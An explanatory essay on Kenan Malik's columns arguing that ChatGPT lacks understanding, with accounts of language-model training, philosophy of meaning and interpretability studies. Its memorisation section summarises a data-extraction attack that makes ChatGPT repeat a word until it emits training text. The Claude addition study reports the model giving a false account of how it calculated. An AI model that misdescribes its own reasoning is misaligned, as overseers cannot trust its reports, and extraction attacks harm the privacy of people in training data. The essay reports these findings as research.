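# Kenan Malik's columns on ChatGPT, fluent text and understanding

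## The columns and the technology they describe

Since December 2022, the British writer and broadcaster Kenan Malik has argued in the Observer newspaper that ChatGPT and similar programs produce fluent text without understanding it. ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Malik says such programs process symbols without regard to their meaning and have "negligible understanding" of the real world. He also warns that people easily mistake the programs' plausible text for the truth.

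Malik studied neurobiology at Sussex and the history and philosophy of science at Imperial College London. Before he wrote about chatbots, he wrote *Man, Beast and Zombie* (2000), and the psychologist Keith Harris noted in a 2003 review that one of the questions behind the book was "Are minds just machines?" The zombie of the title is a being that seems perfectly alert but has no consciousness. Malik complained that modern scientists and philosophers had come to see people that way. ChatGPT was a natural subject for him because a program that talks well and means nothing by it is fairly close to such a zombie.

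### The columns

Malik reposts his Observer columns on his blog, Pandaemonium, under titles of his own. He had written about machines and meaning in 2018 and 2020, but six later columns carry the case against ChatGPT and its successors:

- 11 December 2022. In *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine* Malik argues that ChatGPT is a persuasive mimic of human language, and that meaning, which is everything to people, is irrelevant to a computer.
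- 11 June 2023. *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* opens with Randal Quran Reid, a Black man who spent six days in jail because of a false facial recognition match, and its thesis is that fantasies about future AI hide the harm people already do with it.
- 26 November 2023. The week after OpenAI's board sacked and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Malik argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* that alarm about AI rests on an inflated idea of what it can do, and that the people who control it are the real worry.
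- 10 March 2024. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the occasion of *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, where Malik accuses technology companies of using fear of their own products to escape public scrutiny.
- 2 February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap chatbot that rattled American stock markets, and *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* gives Malik's explanation: the AI business depends on hype, and DeepSeek had punctured it.
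- 3 August 2025. *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity* is about the value of knowledge and the place of AI, and the print edition carried it under the headline *AI thrives where thinking is devalued*.

Malik gave his next ten columns to other subjects, among them immigration, free speech and opera.

The headlines in this list are a poor guide to what the columns say. The Observer ran the December 2022 column under a headline with the words "only humans can detect its fluent bullshit", but Malik doesn't claim this in the column. He worries there that machines are far better at bullshitting than people are, which gives little reason to think people will always see through them. He also credits the phrase "fluent bullshitter" to "another critic".

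Only the December 2022 column has language and meaning as its main subject. In the columns of June 2023, November 2023 and March 2024, the claim that the systems understand next to nothing takes up two or three sentences in the middle of an argument about power. It supports that argument because, if it is true, fear that the systems will wipe out humanity looks foolish, and the reader can turn to surveillance and biased algorithms instead. Malik gives his reasons for the claim only in the first column.

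### The paragraph that ChatGPT wrote

That column begins with three sentences which say that hype around chatbots is growing "as the capabilities of natural language processing technology continue to advance", but that there are valid concerns about their limits. Malik then writes, "No, I didn't write that." He had asked ChatGPT to write, in his style, the opening paragraph of an article sceptical of ChatGPT's abilities. He calls the result an impressive attempt and quibbles only with its "stolid prose".

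The machine-written opening paragraph works well as a demonstration, because readers assumed that a person was expressing doubts. It has the form of an opinion (there is hype, however there are concerns) but gives no example of a ChatGPT error. Malik gives some a few lines later, including the program's answer that nine women can produce one baby in one month. The contrast illustrates his point about surface and depth before he argues for it.

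It is unclear how much ChatGPT's paragraph proves. A short, general introduction is among the easiest things to request, since thousands of articles open this way, and Malik does not mention how many attempts he made. Still, the paragraph is evidence of some ability, because the request had several parts: write an opening, make it sceptical, make ChatGPT the target, and imitate a named columnist. The program managed all of them except perhaps the last. Whatever one thinks about meaning, something in the system had to work out what the request required, and knowing how the system produces text helps show what that something might be.

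### How a language model produces text

First, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. The model passes the sequence of numbers through many layers of arithmetic, in which the representation of each token picks up information from the tokens before it. The last layer produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

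Suppose the text so far is "The kettle began to". The model might give these probabilities for the next token (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| whistle | 0.46 |
| boil | 0.38 |
| steam | 0.07 |
| sing | 0.03 |
| all other tokens together | 0.06 |

The software then chooses one, usually by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, because always taking the most likely option tends to produce dull, repetitive text. Often it first adjusts the probabilities to favour the likelier options somewhat more. If it draws "boil", the sentence becomes "The kettle began to boil", and the whole of it goes back into the model, which computes new probabilities. This time a full stop may be the most likely, with "over" and "and" some way behind. The cycle repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. A thousand-word essay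 takes well over a thousand rounds.

The probabilities come from training. The model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in its arithmetic, start out random, so its predictions are random too. The training program gives the model a stretch of real text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that came next, and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token was "boil", the penalty is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97; if it was "sing", the penalty is −ln 0.03, or about 3.51. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After this has been repeated over an enormous quantity of text, and without anyone writing a rule about kettles, the model gives "boil" a high probability after "The kettle began to" and a low one after "The cat began to".

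### Training after the first stage

After only this first stage, a model continues documents well but is bad at answering people. Given a question, it may continue with four more, as if writing an exam paper. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI trained its model further using human judgement. People wrote example conversations for it to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the first so that its answers would score higher with the second. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It explains much of what struck people about ChatGPT in 2022, such as its politeness and its readiness to follow an instruction like Malik's. The method also has a built-in weakness, because it rewards answers that raters like, and raters can like a confident answer that is wrong.

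A later kind of training replaces the rater with automatic checks where possible. The developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass. The model produces many attempts at each problem, usually with long working before the answer, and the training program makes the successful attempts more probable. OpenAI brought this approach to wide notice with its o1 model in September 2024. DeepSeek described its own version in a January 2025 technical report. One of its experimental models, which had no human demonstrations of reasoning to copy at this stage, went from solving 15.6 per cent of the problems in a demanding American school mathematics competition to 71 per cent.

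In the first stage, the program's probabilities estimate what would come next in a human document. After these later stages, the program still works token by token, but its probabilities also reflect what raters preferred and which attempts reached the right answer.

### Malik's descriptions of the technology

Malik's fullest account of the technology is fairly accurate. In December 2022 he wrote that ChatGPT finds statistical regularities in huge amounts of human text, learns which words go together, and so can predict what should come next. This is a correct but brief description of the first stage of training. He repeated the short version in November 2023 and March 2024, when he attributed the illusion of conversation to how well the systems predict the next word. That version omits the human ratings, which were already part of ChatGPT's training when he first wrote about it and contribute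 a good deal to the illusion. He was also slightly wrong to say in the first column that every conversation joins the databank used to improve the program. OpenAI could use conversations in later training, but talking to a model does not itself change its parameters.

Predicting the next word can be easy or hard. A model can continue "The kettle began to" with little more than a sense of which words often appear together, but it needs some procedure for working out the answer if it is to continue "17 × 24 =" with 408 and do the same for sums that appear nowhere in its training text. "It only predicts the next word" is true in both cases, and it leaves open what happens inside the model in the second.

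Malik's description from June 2023, that ChatGPT is "supremely good at cutting and pasting text", is worse. He also called it little more than a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper for a program that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The two descriptions don't fit together well, because drawing words by probability is different from copying passages. The model uses its parameters to compute each token afresh and has no library of passages to cut from. The opening paragraph that ChatGPT wrote for an earlier column of Malik's is a counterexample to the cut-and-paste description. ChatGPT had then been public for less than two weeks, and its training text dated from before its release, so it had no sceptical articles about itself to paste from. The most one can say for the description is that the paragraph consists largely of stock expressions, with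 the new name in the right places.

Models can, however, memorise text. When a passage appears often in the training data, as a famous speech or a software licence might, the model may learn it so strongly that the most likely next token is repeatedly the original one, and the output is a copy. In November 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that this also happens with more obscure text. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it stopped repeating and produced other text, some of it word for word from the training data. The team recovered more than ten thousand such passages for about $200. This copying matters for copyright and privacy, but it does not explain how models usually answer ordinary questions.

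An account of the newer training would have been most useful in the February 2025 column, because DeepSeek used that training to build R1. Malik judged that R1 was technically no advance on existing language models and that its importance lay in its low cost. That was defensible, since OpenAI's o1 had come first. But he described progress in AI mainly as "scaling up", meaning bigger models, more data and more computing power, and did not discuss training on problems with checkable answers. He did grant in the same column that AI can surpass humans in specific fields, and his first example was solving mathematical problems.

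### Two senses of "understanding"

That concession is hard to reconcile with "negligible understanding" unless "understanding" has more than one sense, as it does in Malik's columns. In the strong sense, to understand words is to grasp what they mean. A person who says that the kettle is boiling has a kettle in mind. In the weaker sense, understanding is competence, the ability to answer questions, explain things and solve problems correctly, including unfamiliar ones. Someone can test a program's competence by asking what happens if the kettle boils dry, or why water boils sooner on a mountain. It is much less clear how to test whether the program grasps meaning, since any answer it gives is more text.

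In December 2022 Malik distinguished ChatGPT's mistakes, some of which he expected to be "ironed out over time", from the "fundamental problem" that a computer's program does not specify what its symbols mean. In November 2023 he combined the two issues in one sentence, writing that ChatGPT cannot grasp the meanings of words "as humans do" and also "has negligible understanding of the real world". The first claim is a flat denial, with human beings as the standard. The second is a matter of degree, and on its most natural reading it is about competence, so a better model could overturn it. A test score alone would not refute the first claim, and a sound argument for that claim would not show that a language model must get things wrong.

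## The argument that ChatGPT does not grasp meaning

Malik's reasons for the flat denial fill three short paragraphs of the December 2022 column. Malik does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. A computer transforms strings of symbols according to rules, or recognises statistical patterns in them.
2. Neither the rules nor the patterns specify what the symbols mean.
3. For human beings, meaning comes from living as social beings, with bodies, in a shared world.
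4. A computer does not live like that.
5. So the text that ChatGPT produces means nothing to ChatGPT.

Steps 1 and 2 prove little by themselves. A neuroscientist could describe every signal in a woman's brain as she says "The kettle is boiling" without mentioning kettles, and nobody would conclude that she means nothing by it. Malik agrees. In an earlier column, *Debating Humans and Machines* (2018), he wrote that the brain processes underlying thought are mechanical, and that turning them into meaning "requires a social world". On that view, a brain on its own can no more produce meaning than a computer can, so the argument depends on steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is only about where people get meaning, but the conclusion follows only if there is nowhere else to get it.

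### The version of 2018

Malik also took most of the wording for 2022 from his 2018 column, which was about Project Debater, an IBM program that had just argued against human opponents in San Francisco, among them Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debating champion. By Malik's account the program held its own, though at one point it added the word "voiceover" to a sentence, probably because it was borrowing from a video transcript. Malik expected such flaws to disappear with time. He then turned to a "fundamental problem", quoted an expert who said that the system never knows what it is talking about, and set out the argument about symbols. In December 2022 he followed much the same order, except that the expert, this time the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, came after the argument about symbols. Several sentences are identical, including "When we communicate, we communicate meaning." The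 main addition to the passage on symbols is that a program may also "recognise statistical patterns".

Malik was entitled to reuse the argument, since he presents it as a problem for every form of AI. But Project Debater strung together sentences from a library, while ChatGPT generates new sentences from patterns it has learned. His later phrase about "cutting and pasting" suits Project Debater much better. He extended the argument to ChatGPT by adding a few words, without giving a reason why learned patterns should be as empty of meaning as a programmer's rules, although he had at least begun to give one in 2018.

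### Cats, kittens and kettles

Engineers can build a "semantic network", a diagram in which lines join each concept to others. Malik's example was "cat", linked to "animal", to parts such as "four legs" and to behaviour such as "miaow" and "drinks milk". He argued that a machine would not know what "cat" means however many of these links it had, because a link between two words gives the meaning of neither. The machine would still be working only with the form of the symbols.

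It is a pity that he dropped this in 2022, because a language model is in effect a semantic network that builds itself. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal Critical AI, describes the basic method. A program moves along a large body of text, such as the whole of English Wikipedia, and records which words occur within, say, two places of each word. Suppose that the records for four words look like this (the counts are invented, and a real table has many thousands of columns):

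| Word | near "purred" | near "fed" | near "vet" | near "boiled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| kitten | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| kettle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, which is a list of numbers. To compare two words, the program multiplies their rows entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "cat" and "dog" this gives 62 / (10.77 × 8.60), or 0.67. "Cat" and "kitten" score 0.99, although nobody linked them by hand, and "cat" and "kettle" score only 0.06. In practice the software also compresses each row to a few hundred numbers, and in one real set of such vectors the nearest neighbours of "queen" include "princess", "king", "coronation" and "crown". A modern language model also recomputes each word's vector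 in its context, so "bat" gets different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

Malik's answer still holds against the idea that such links determine what "cat" refers to. Replacing every word in the text with its own code number would leave all the counts unchanged. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. They argue that if its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and outputs. In that case, the parameters cannot be what makes "cat" refer to cats.

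But no real community writes like that. "Purred" turns up near "cat" because cats purr. If "cat" meant kettle, people would use it in different sentences, unless all the other words had changed their meanings to match. So the pattern of words carries a good deal of information about the things they describe. Malik describes symbols as having an outside and an inside, which makes the two look more separate than they are. But someone who knew every link between words and nothing else could answer most questions about cats and still be unable to pick one out.

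Some words may have meaning without any connection to the world. "And" refers to nothing, and on one view its meaning is the inferences it allows: from "A and B" to A, from "A and B" to B, and from A and B separately to "A and B". On that view, a model that followed this pattern would mean by "and" what people mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, so the pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it joins already mean something.

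### Where people get meaning

Step 3 rests on a chapter of *Man, Beast and Zombie*. Murphy (2016), in *Kenan Malik's Extended Mind*, summarises the chapter's argument: language structures the human mind, language is public, and so the mind is public. Malik drew support from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many Westerners, Malik noted, have separate ideas of "ash" and "elm" but don't know how to tell the trees apart. They can still refer to each tree because they rely on gardeners, botanists and other specialists who know the difference. Malik quotes Putnam's phrase for this, that reference is "socially fixed". In *Agonising nature of humans* (2001), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the geneticist Gabriel Dover noted that Malik rejects both John Searle, who locates the mind in the brain's hardware, and Daniel Dennett, who locates it in software, because both put it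 inside the head. Malik summed up the wider theme in *Materialism, mechanism and the human mind*, an essay for New Humanist, arguing that people are natural objects but also subjects with purposes of their own.

The phrase "embodied and embedded", which appears in the 2022 argument but not the 2018 one, comes from a column about AI and Covid-19, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Malik, 2020). In it, Malik takes up a distinction between reckoning and judgment made by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. Reckoning is calculation, including pattern recognition. Judgment is deliberate thought that carries an ethical commitment and suits the situation. A being with judgment can tell a representation from the thing it represents and gives priority to the thing. It must also, in Smith's words, "give a damn". A program may be better than a nurse at sorting hospital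 patients by urgency, but only the nurse is committed to the patients.

Unlike the symbol argument, this suggests that words mean something *to* somebody because the things they are about matter to that person. But Malik now has three conditions (a community, a body and concern for things), and a robot could have a body yet care about nothing. He never says whether a speaker needs all three.

### The room, the octopus and the parrot

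Searle made the contrast between syntax and semantics famous with the Chinese Room, an argument that Malik's columns do not name. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify characters by shape alone and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. People outside treat the incoming characters as questions about a story and the outgoing ones as answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, but he understands none of the Chinese. He concludes that no program is enough for understanding.

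According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system of man, rules and scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that a person is different from a process he carries out. The process may understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, provided that it meets the other conditions for understanding. This seems right as far as it goes, since a man who follows a chess program's instructions by hand could play a strong game without knowing that it was chess. Malik's claim that "To a computer, meaning is irrelevant" is easy to accept of the chip that does the arithmetic, which is in the same position as the man,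 but the trained model is a better candidate for understanding.

Searle's second answer is that the Chinese-speaking part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, while the English-speaking part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. His objection is now that the Chinese-speaking part lacks a connection with hamburgers, and a machine might acquire one. Edmonds (2024), in *Thought experiment 1*, quotes the philosopher Tim Crane as saying that it is less obvious that the room cannot understand once it has legs, hands and ears.

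The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make that missing connection central to their argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people use e to convey. Understanding e means recovering i. They argue that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn these pairs.

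They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns how one of them tends to reply, then cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. It manages small talk, and when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers plausibly with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it cannot connect the words with bears or sticks.

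The bear example has turned out to be a poor forecast about chatbots. When Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give usable advice. Bender and Koller's theoretical argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, which is a narrower claim than its admirers tend to assume. They accept that a system might learn some meaning from text together with photographs, and even that it might learn what Java programs mean from code with tests attached, if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Developers now train models on tests of this kind, and ChatGPT has accepted images since 2023, so on Bender and Koller's own terms their argument no longer settles whether the leading systems grasp meaning.

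They do offer the best evidence for Malik's step 3. In one experiment they cite, toddlers learned a new word when the adult saying it was attending to the same thing as the child, but not when the adult spoke from behind a screen. Children evidently need to interact with other people to learn a language. It doesn't follow that every learner does, and ChatGPT learned at least the form of English without such interaction.

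A year later Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which gave language models the "stochastic parrot" label. Readers find a model's text coherent, they say, because people look for an intention behind any text in a language they know. When Malik used the label in June 2023, he introduced it with "as one study put it", which makes it sound like a finding. It is closer to a corollary of Bender and Koller's argument, with some support from experiments on BERT, a Google model. In one experiment, BERT's good score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance once researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that certain words no longer gave away the answers.

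Most of the parrots paper is about other dangers. Malik shares its concern with bias and disinformation, and wants people to answer for what machines do. But he does not discuss the environmental impact, which Bender and colleagues put first, in either that column or the one of December 2022. They cite an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one training procedure, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. He also does not mention in either column datasets too large for anyone to document, the research effort that goes into beating benchmarks, or people such as the Maldivians, who may lose their islands to climate change while companies build few models for their language.

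All these writers deny that the machine understands, but they disagree about what it lacks:

| Argument | What is missing | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's power to produce understanding | A machine with equivalent causal powers |
| Bender and Koller | The link between words and what people use them to convey | Text combined with pictures, interaction or other clues to intent |
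| Bender and colleagues | Communicative intent, and any model of the world or of the reader | Not stated |
| Malik | Life in a community of thinking, feeling beings | Not stated |

Malik can't simply rely on Searle's authority, because he accepts only the half of Searle's argument that is about programs. He rejected the half about brains in 2000. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model lacks a model of the world, since a thought experiment about an octopus can't settle that.

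### Whether the words mean anything

Putnam's tree example poses some difficulty for Malik. If reference is socially fixed, a speaker can use a word properly while knowing almost nothing about what it stands for, and perhaps a language model can too. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) make this case in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. But if Luke, a student, texts the same sentence, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano (Kurt Gödel proved it), even if all he has ever read about Peano is one sentence with the same mistake. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name leads back to the man. A language model gets its words from the same community, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of the forms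 in its training text may be enough for its words to refer.

They do not claim to have proved this. The answer depends on whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant way. They leave that open, but they think ChatGPT looks more like Luke than like the ants. They also imagine Izzy, who has been kept in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with others is through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse this way, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. Malik could accept it too, since Izzy thinks and feels, but he would then have to admit that very little bodily life in a shared world is enough.

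Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she has said something false, although everyone around her can see the sports bat, so her intention must help to fix what "bat" means. Using a name learned from others also requires an intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, a founder of the tradition on which Mandelkern and Linzen rely, who observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the same man. They argue that a model has no such intentions, not even unspoken ones, because it is trained only on which tokens follow which. When it answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning a bat, there is no fact about which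 sort of bat it means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers supply "ersatz meaning".

Part of this argument rests on a doubtful description of the technology. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever sense the text uses. That is true when the word enters the model, but later layers give it a different vector in each context. This is at least the kind of internal difference that could separate the two senses, though it is harder to say whether it could ever amount to an intention.

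Their conclusion is also awkward for Malik. A sentence with no meaning cannot be false, yet he complains that ChatGPT is persuasively wrong, for instance about whether nine women can produce a baby in one month. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call such a sentence false on its most natural interpretation, which comes close to granting it a meaning in English. It seems simpler to say that the words have their ordinary meanings, and to ask separately whether they mean anything to the model. A printed railway timetable, for example, tells passengers when the train leaves even though it means nothing to the printer. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does.

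Malik's wording fits this reading, since he writes that ChatGPT does not know "what is meaningful to itself". Mandelkern and Linzen therefore weaken the support for his view without refuting it. If society fixes what words refer to, the machine's symbols do not lack reference, and Malik has to look for the missing "inside" in the speaker. The best candidate in Malik's columns is Smith's idea that things must matter to the speaker. Malik may well be right that nothing matters to ChatGPT, but that is a claim about what sort of thing ChatGPT is, and it does not follow from the fact that computers manipulate symbols.

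Some critics have lost patience with descriptions of chatbots as parrots. In February 2026 a commentator wrote in The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* that this vocabulary was starting to look like "incurious scepticism", and that its users were protecting concepts they had never properly examined. The commentator cited the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who spent a morning getting Anthropic's model Claude to write a paper in political theory and judged it good enough for a serious journal with minor revisions. Mounk's assessment is evidence of Claude's competence, but it doesn't settle whether Claude grasps meaning. The charge is only half fair to Malik, who had examined the concept of meaning at length two decades before ChatGPT but was less curious about the machine. He responded to ChatGPT by reusing a passage he had written about an older kind of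 system, and cut the objection that the new one had made pressing.

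## Whether language models understand the world

In June 2023 Malik wrote that ChatGPT has "negligible understanding of the real world". He used the same words in November 2023 and in March 2024, when he also applied them to Claude 3, which Anthropic had released the week before. Taken as a claim about competence, this is testable, but Malik gives no evidence for it in any of the three columns. The closest he comes is a list of mistakes from December 2022.

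### The mistakes of 2022

Malik reported three false answers from ChatGPT. It said that nine women could have a baby in one month because one woman can have a baby in nine, that a kilo of compressed air is lighter than a kilo of beef, and that crushed glass is a healthy dietary supplement. The examples are well chosen. The baby question resembles a school problem about workers digging a ditch, and ChatGPT gave the answer that would be right for ditches. The kilo question states that both things weigh a kilo, so answering it requires no physics. Anyone who followed the advice about glass could have ended up in hospital.

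But Malik predicted that GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, would "make fewer errors". He mentioned GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, in the column where he first called ChatGPT's understanding negligible. If the mistakes of 2022 showed poor understanding, fewer mistakes should show better understanding, yet his verdict stayed the same across three columns and several models.

Malik could reply that a pupil who memorises the answers to past exam papers also makes fewer mistakes, but understands no more than before. If language models improved only in that way, he could repeat his verdict about every new version. So it matters how a model arrives at its answers, and researchers have found ways to examine this.

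### Boards and stories

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of the moves so far does not directly show each disc's current colour, so anyone using the list to find the legal moves has to work out the colours first.

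Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million such lists, taken from games of random legal moves. They gave it only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, with no rules or picture of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. To rule out memorising, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games that were not in its training data was 0.02 per cent.

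The team then trained a much smaller network, known as a probe, to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent when it used a model with random parameters. A model can contain information that it doesn't use, so the team altered the internal numbers until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour, then let the model carry on. Its predicted moves now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Its original predictions had averaged 2.68 errors when measured against the altered board. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

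This challenges the view that training on strings of symbols can teach a program only which symbols tend to go together. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board. But Othello is a tiny world in which the list of moves determines everything, while no text determines everything about babies or glass.

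In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested people and language models on short computer-generated stories. Characters picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, and the reader had to say where a particular object ended up. When people had to type the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent on the simplest stories to 65 per cent on the most complicated ones they read. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were right nearly every time.

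The comparison gives the models an advantage, because people had only 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while the whole text stays available to a model. Two other results are more informative. The models did just as well when made-up words replaced the names of the objects, so they were not relying on familiar associations such as milk and fridge. And a model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people. That model dates from 2023, the year Malik first wrote of "negligible understanding".

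### Inside a commercial model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features activated which others, then checked their conclusions by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

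When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". It could have memorised the sentence, and the researchers found a shortcut roughly like that. They also found two steps, one from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

They also studied rhyming couplets. Claude writes verse one token at a time, as Malik's account of next-word prediction would suggest, but in about half of the poems they examined, features for the rhyming word were active before the line began. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. So a program that outputs one word at a time can still prepare for a word several places ahead.

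Their work on addition is the most useful for judging Malik's view. To add 36 and 59, Claude follows two routes at once. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The feature for "6 plus 9" also became active in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. There it helped to predict the year of publication (1959 + 36 = 1995). Cutting and pasting would not explain why the same feature is used in both cases.

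Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had not used. Malik calls ChatGPT a mimic, and the word fits Claude's explanation but not its calculation. All these examples are successes that Lindsey and colleagues selected, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

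### Planets without gravity

A model can also predict something extremely well without having found the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems, until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravitation:

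F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team trained the model further on examples of correct forces and had it predict others. They then used a program to search for the formula behind the predictions, and it found a different law for each sample of solar systems. In one of them, F was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance. The test was fair, because the same search recovered Newton's law every time when they gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities.

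Vafa and colleagues also qualified the Othello result. They further trained an Othello model to output the whole board. Its boards contained mistakes, but the legal moves on an incorrect board were often exactly the same as those on the true board. The model had retained just enough information about the board to predict moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed much of the planetary failure on the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as "cat" and "kettle". Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model received. That number matters because, over a short time step Δt,

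next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

With only two positions to go on, the missing item is the acceleration, which comes from the sun's pull, so the model has to compute something equivalent to the force. With a hundred positions it can do what Johannes Kepler did before Newton and fit an ellipse. Liu and colleagues used probes to see which quantities they could recover from each model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

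| Past positions available | Newton's force | Shape of Kepler's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with a hundred positions also made better predictions. It had Kepler's model, which seems to count as a world model, since Kepler understood a good deal about planets. But the researchers had to restrict the input to get Newton's version, and they knew in advance what they were looking for.

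A sceptic can fairly conclude that good prediction does not prove a grasp of causes. The planetary result is harder to apply to ChatGPT, because the small models had only coordinates to learn from, whereas ChatGPT's training text contains many statements of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also tested three chatbot models from 2025 on a small version of the task. They gave the models a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and most of the resulting predictions were poor. The models are now old and the puzzle was hard, but stating a law is clearly a different ability from recognising where it applies.

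### Performance in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 researchers were giving models much harder questions than the one about beef. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. One problem is to find the width of the main disturbances at a certain height in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. A solver has to set up the flow in three dimensions, solve the equations of fluid motion numerically, extract the right slice and measure it.

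OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with tools for searching the web and running code, solved 49 of the 50, for an average of under $3 each. Without the web it solved 46. The researchers first thought it had got several more wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

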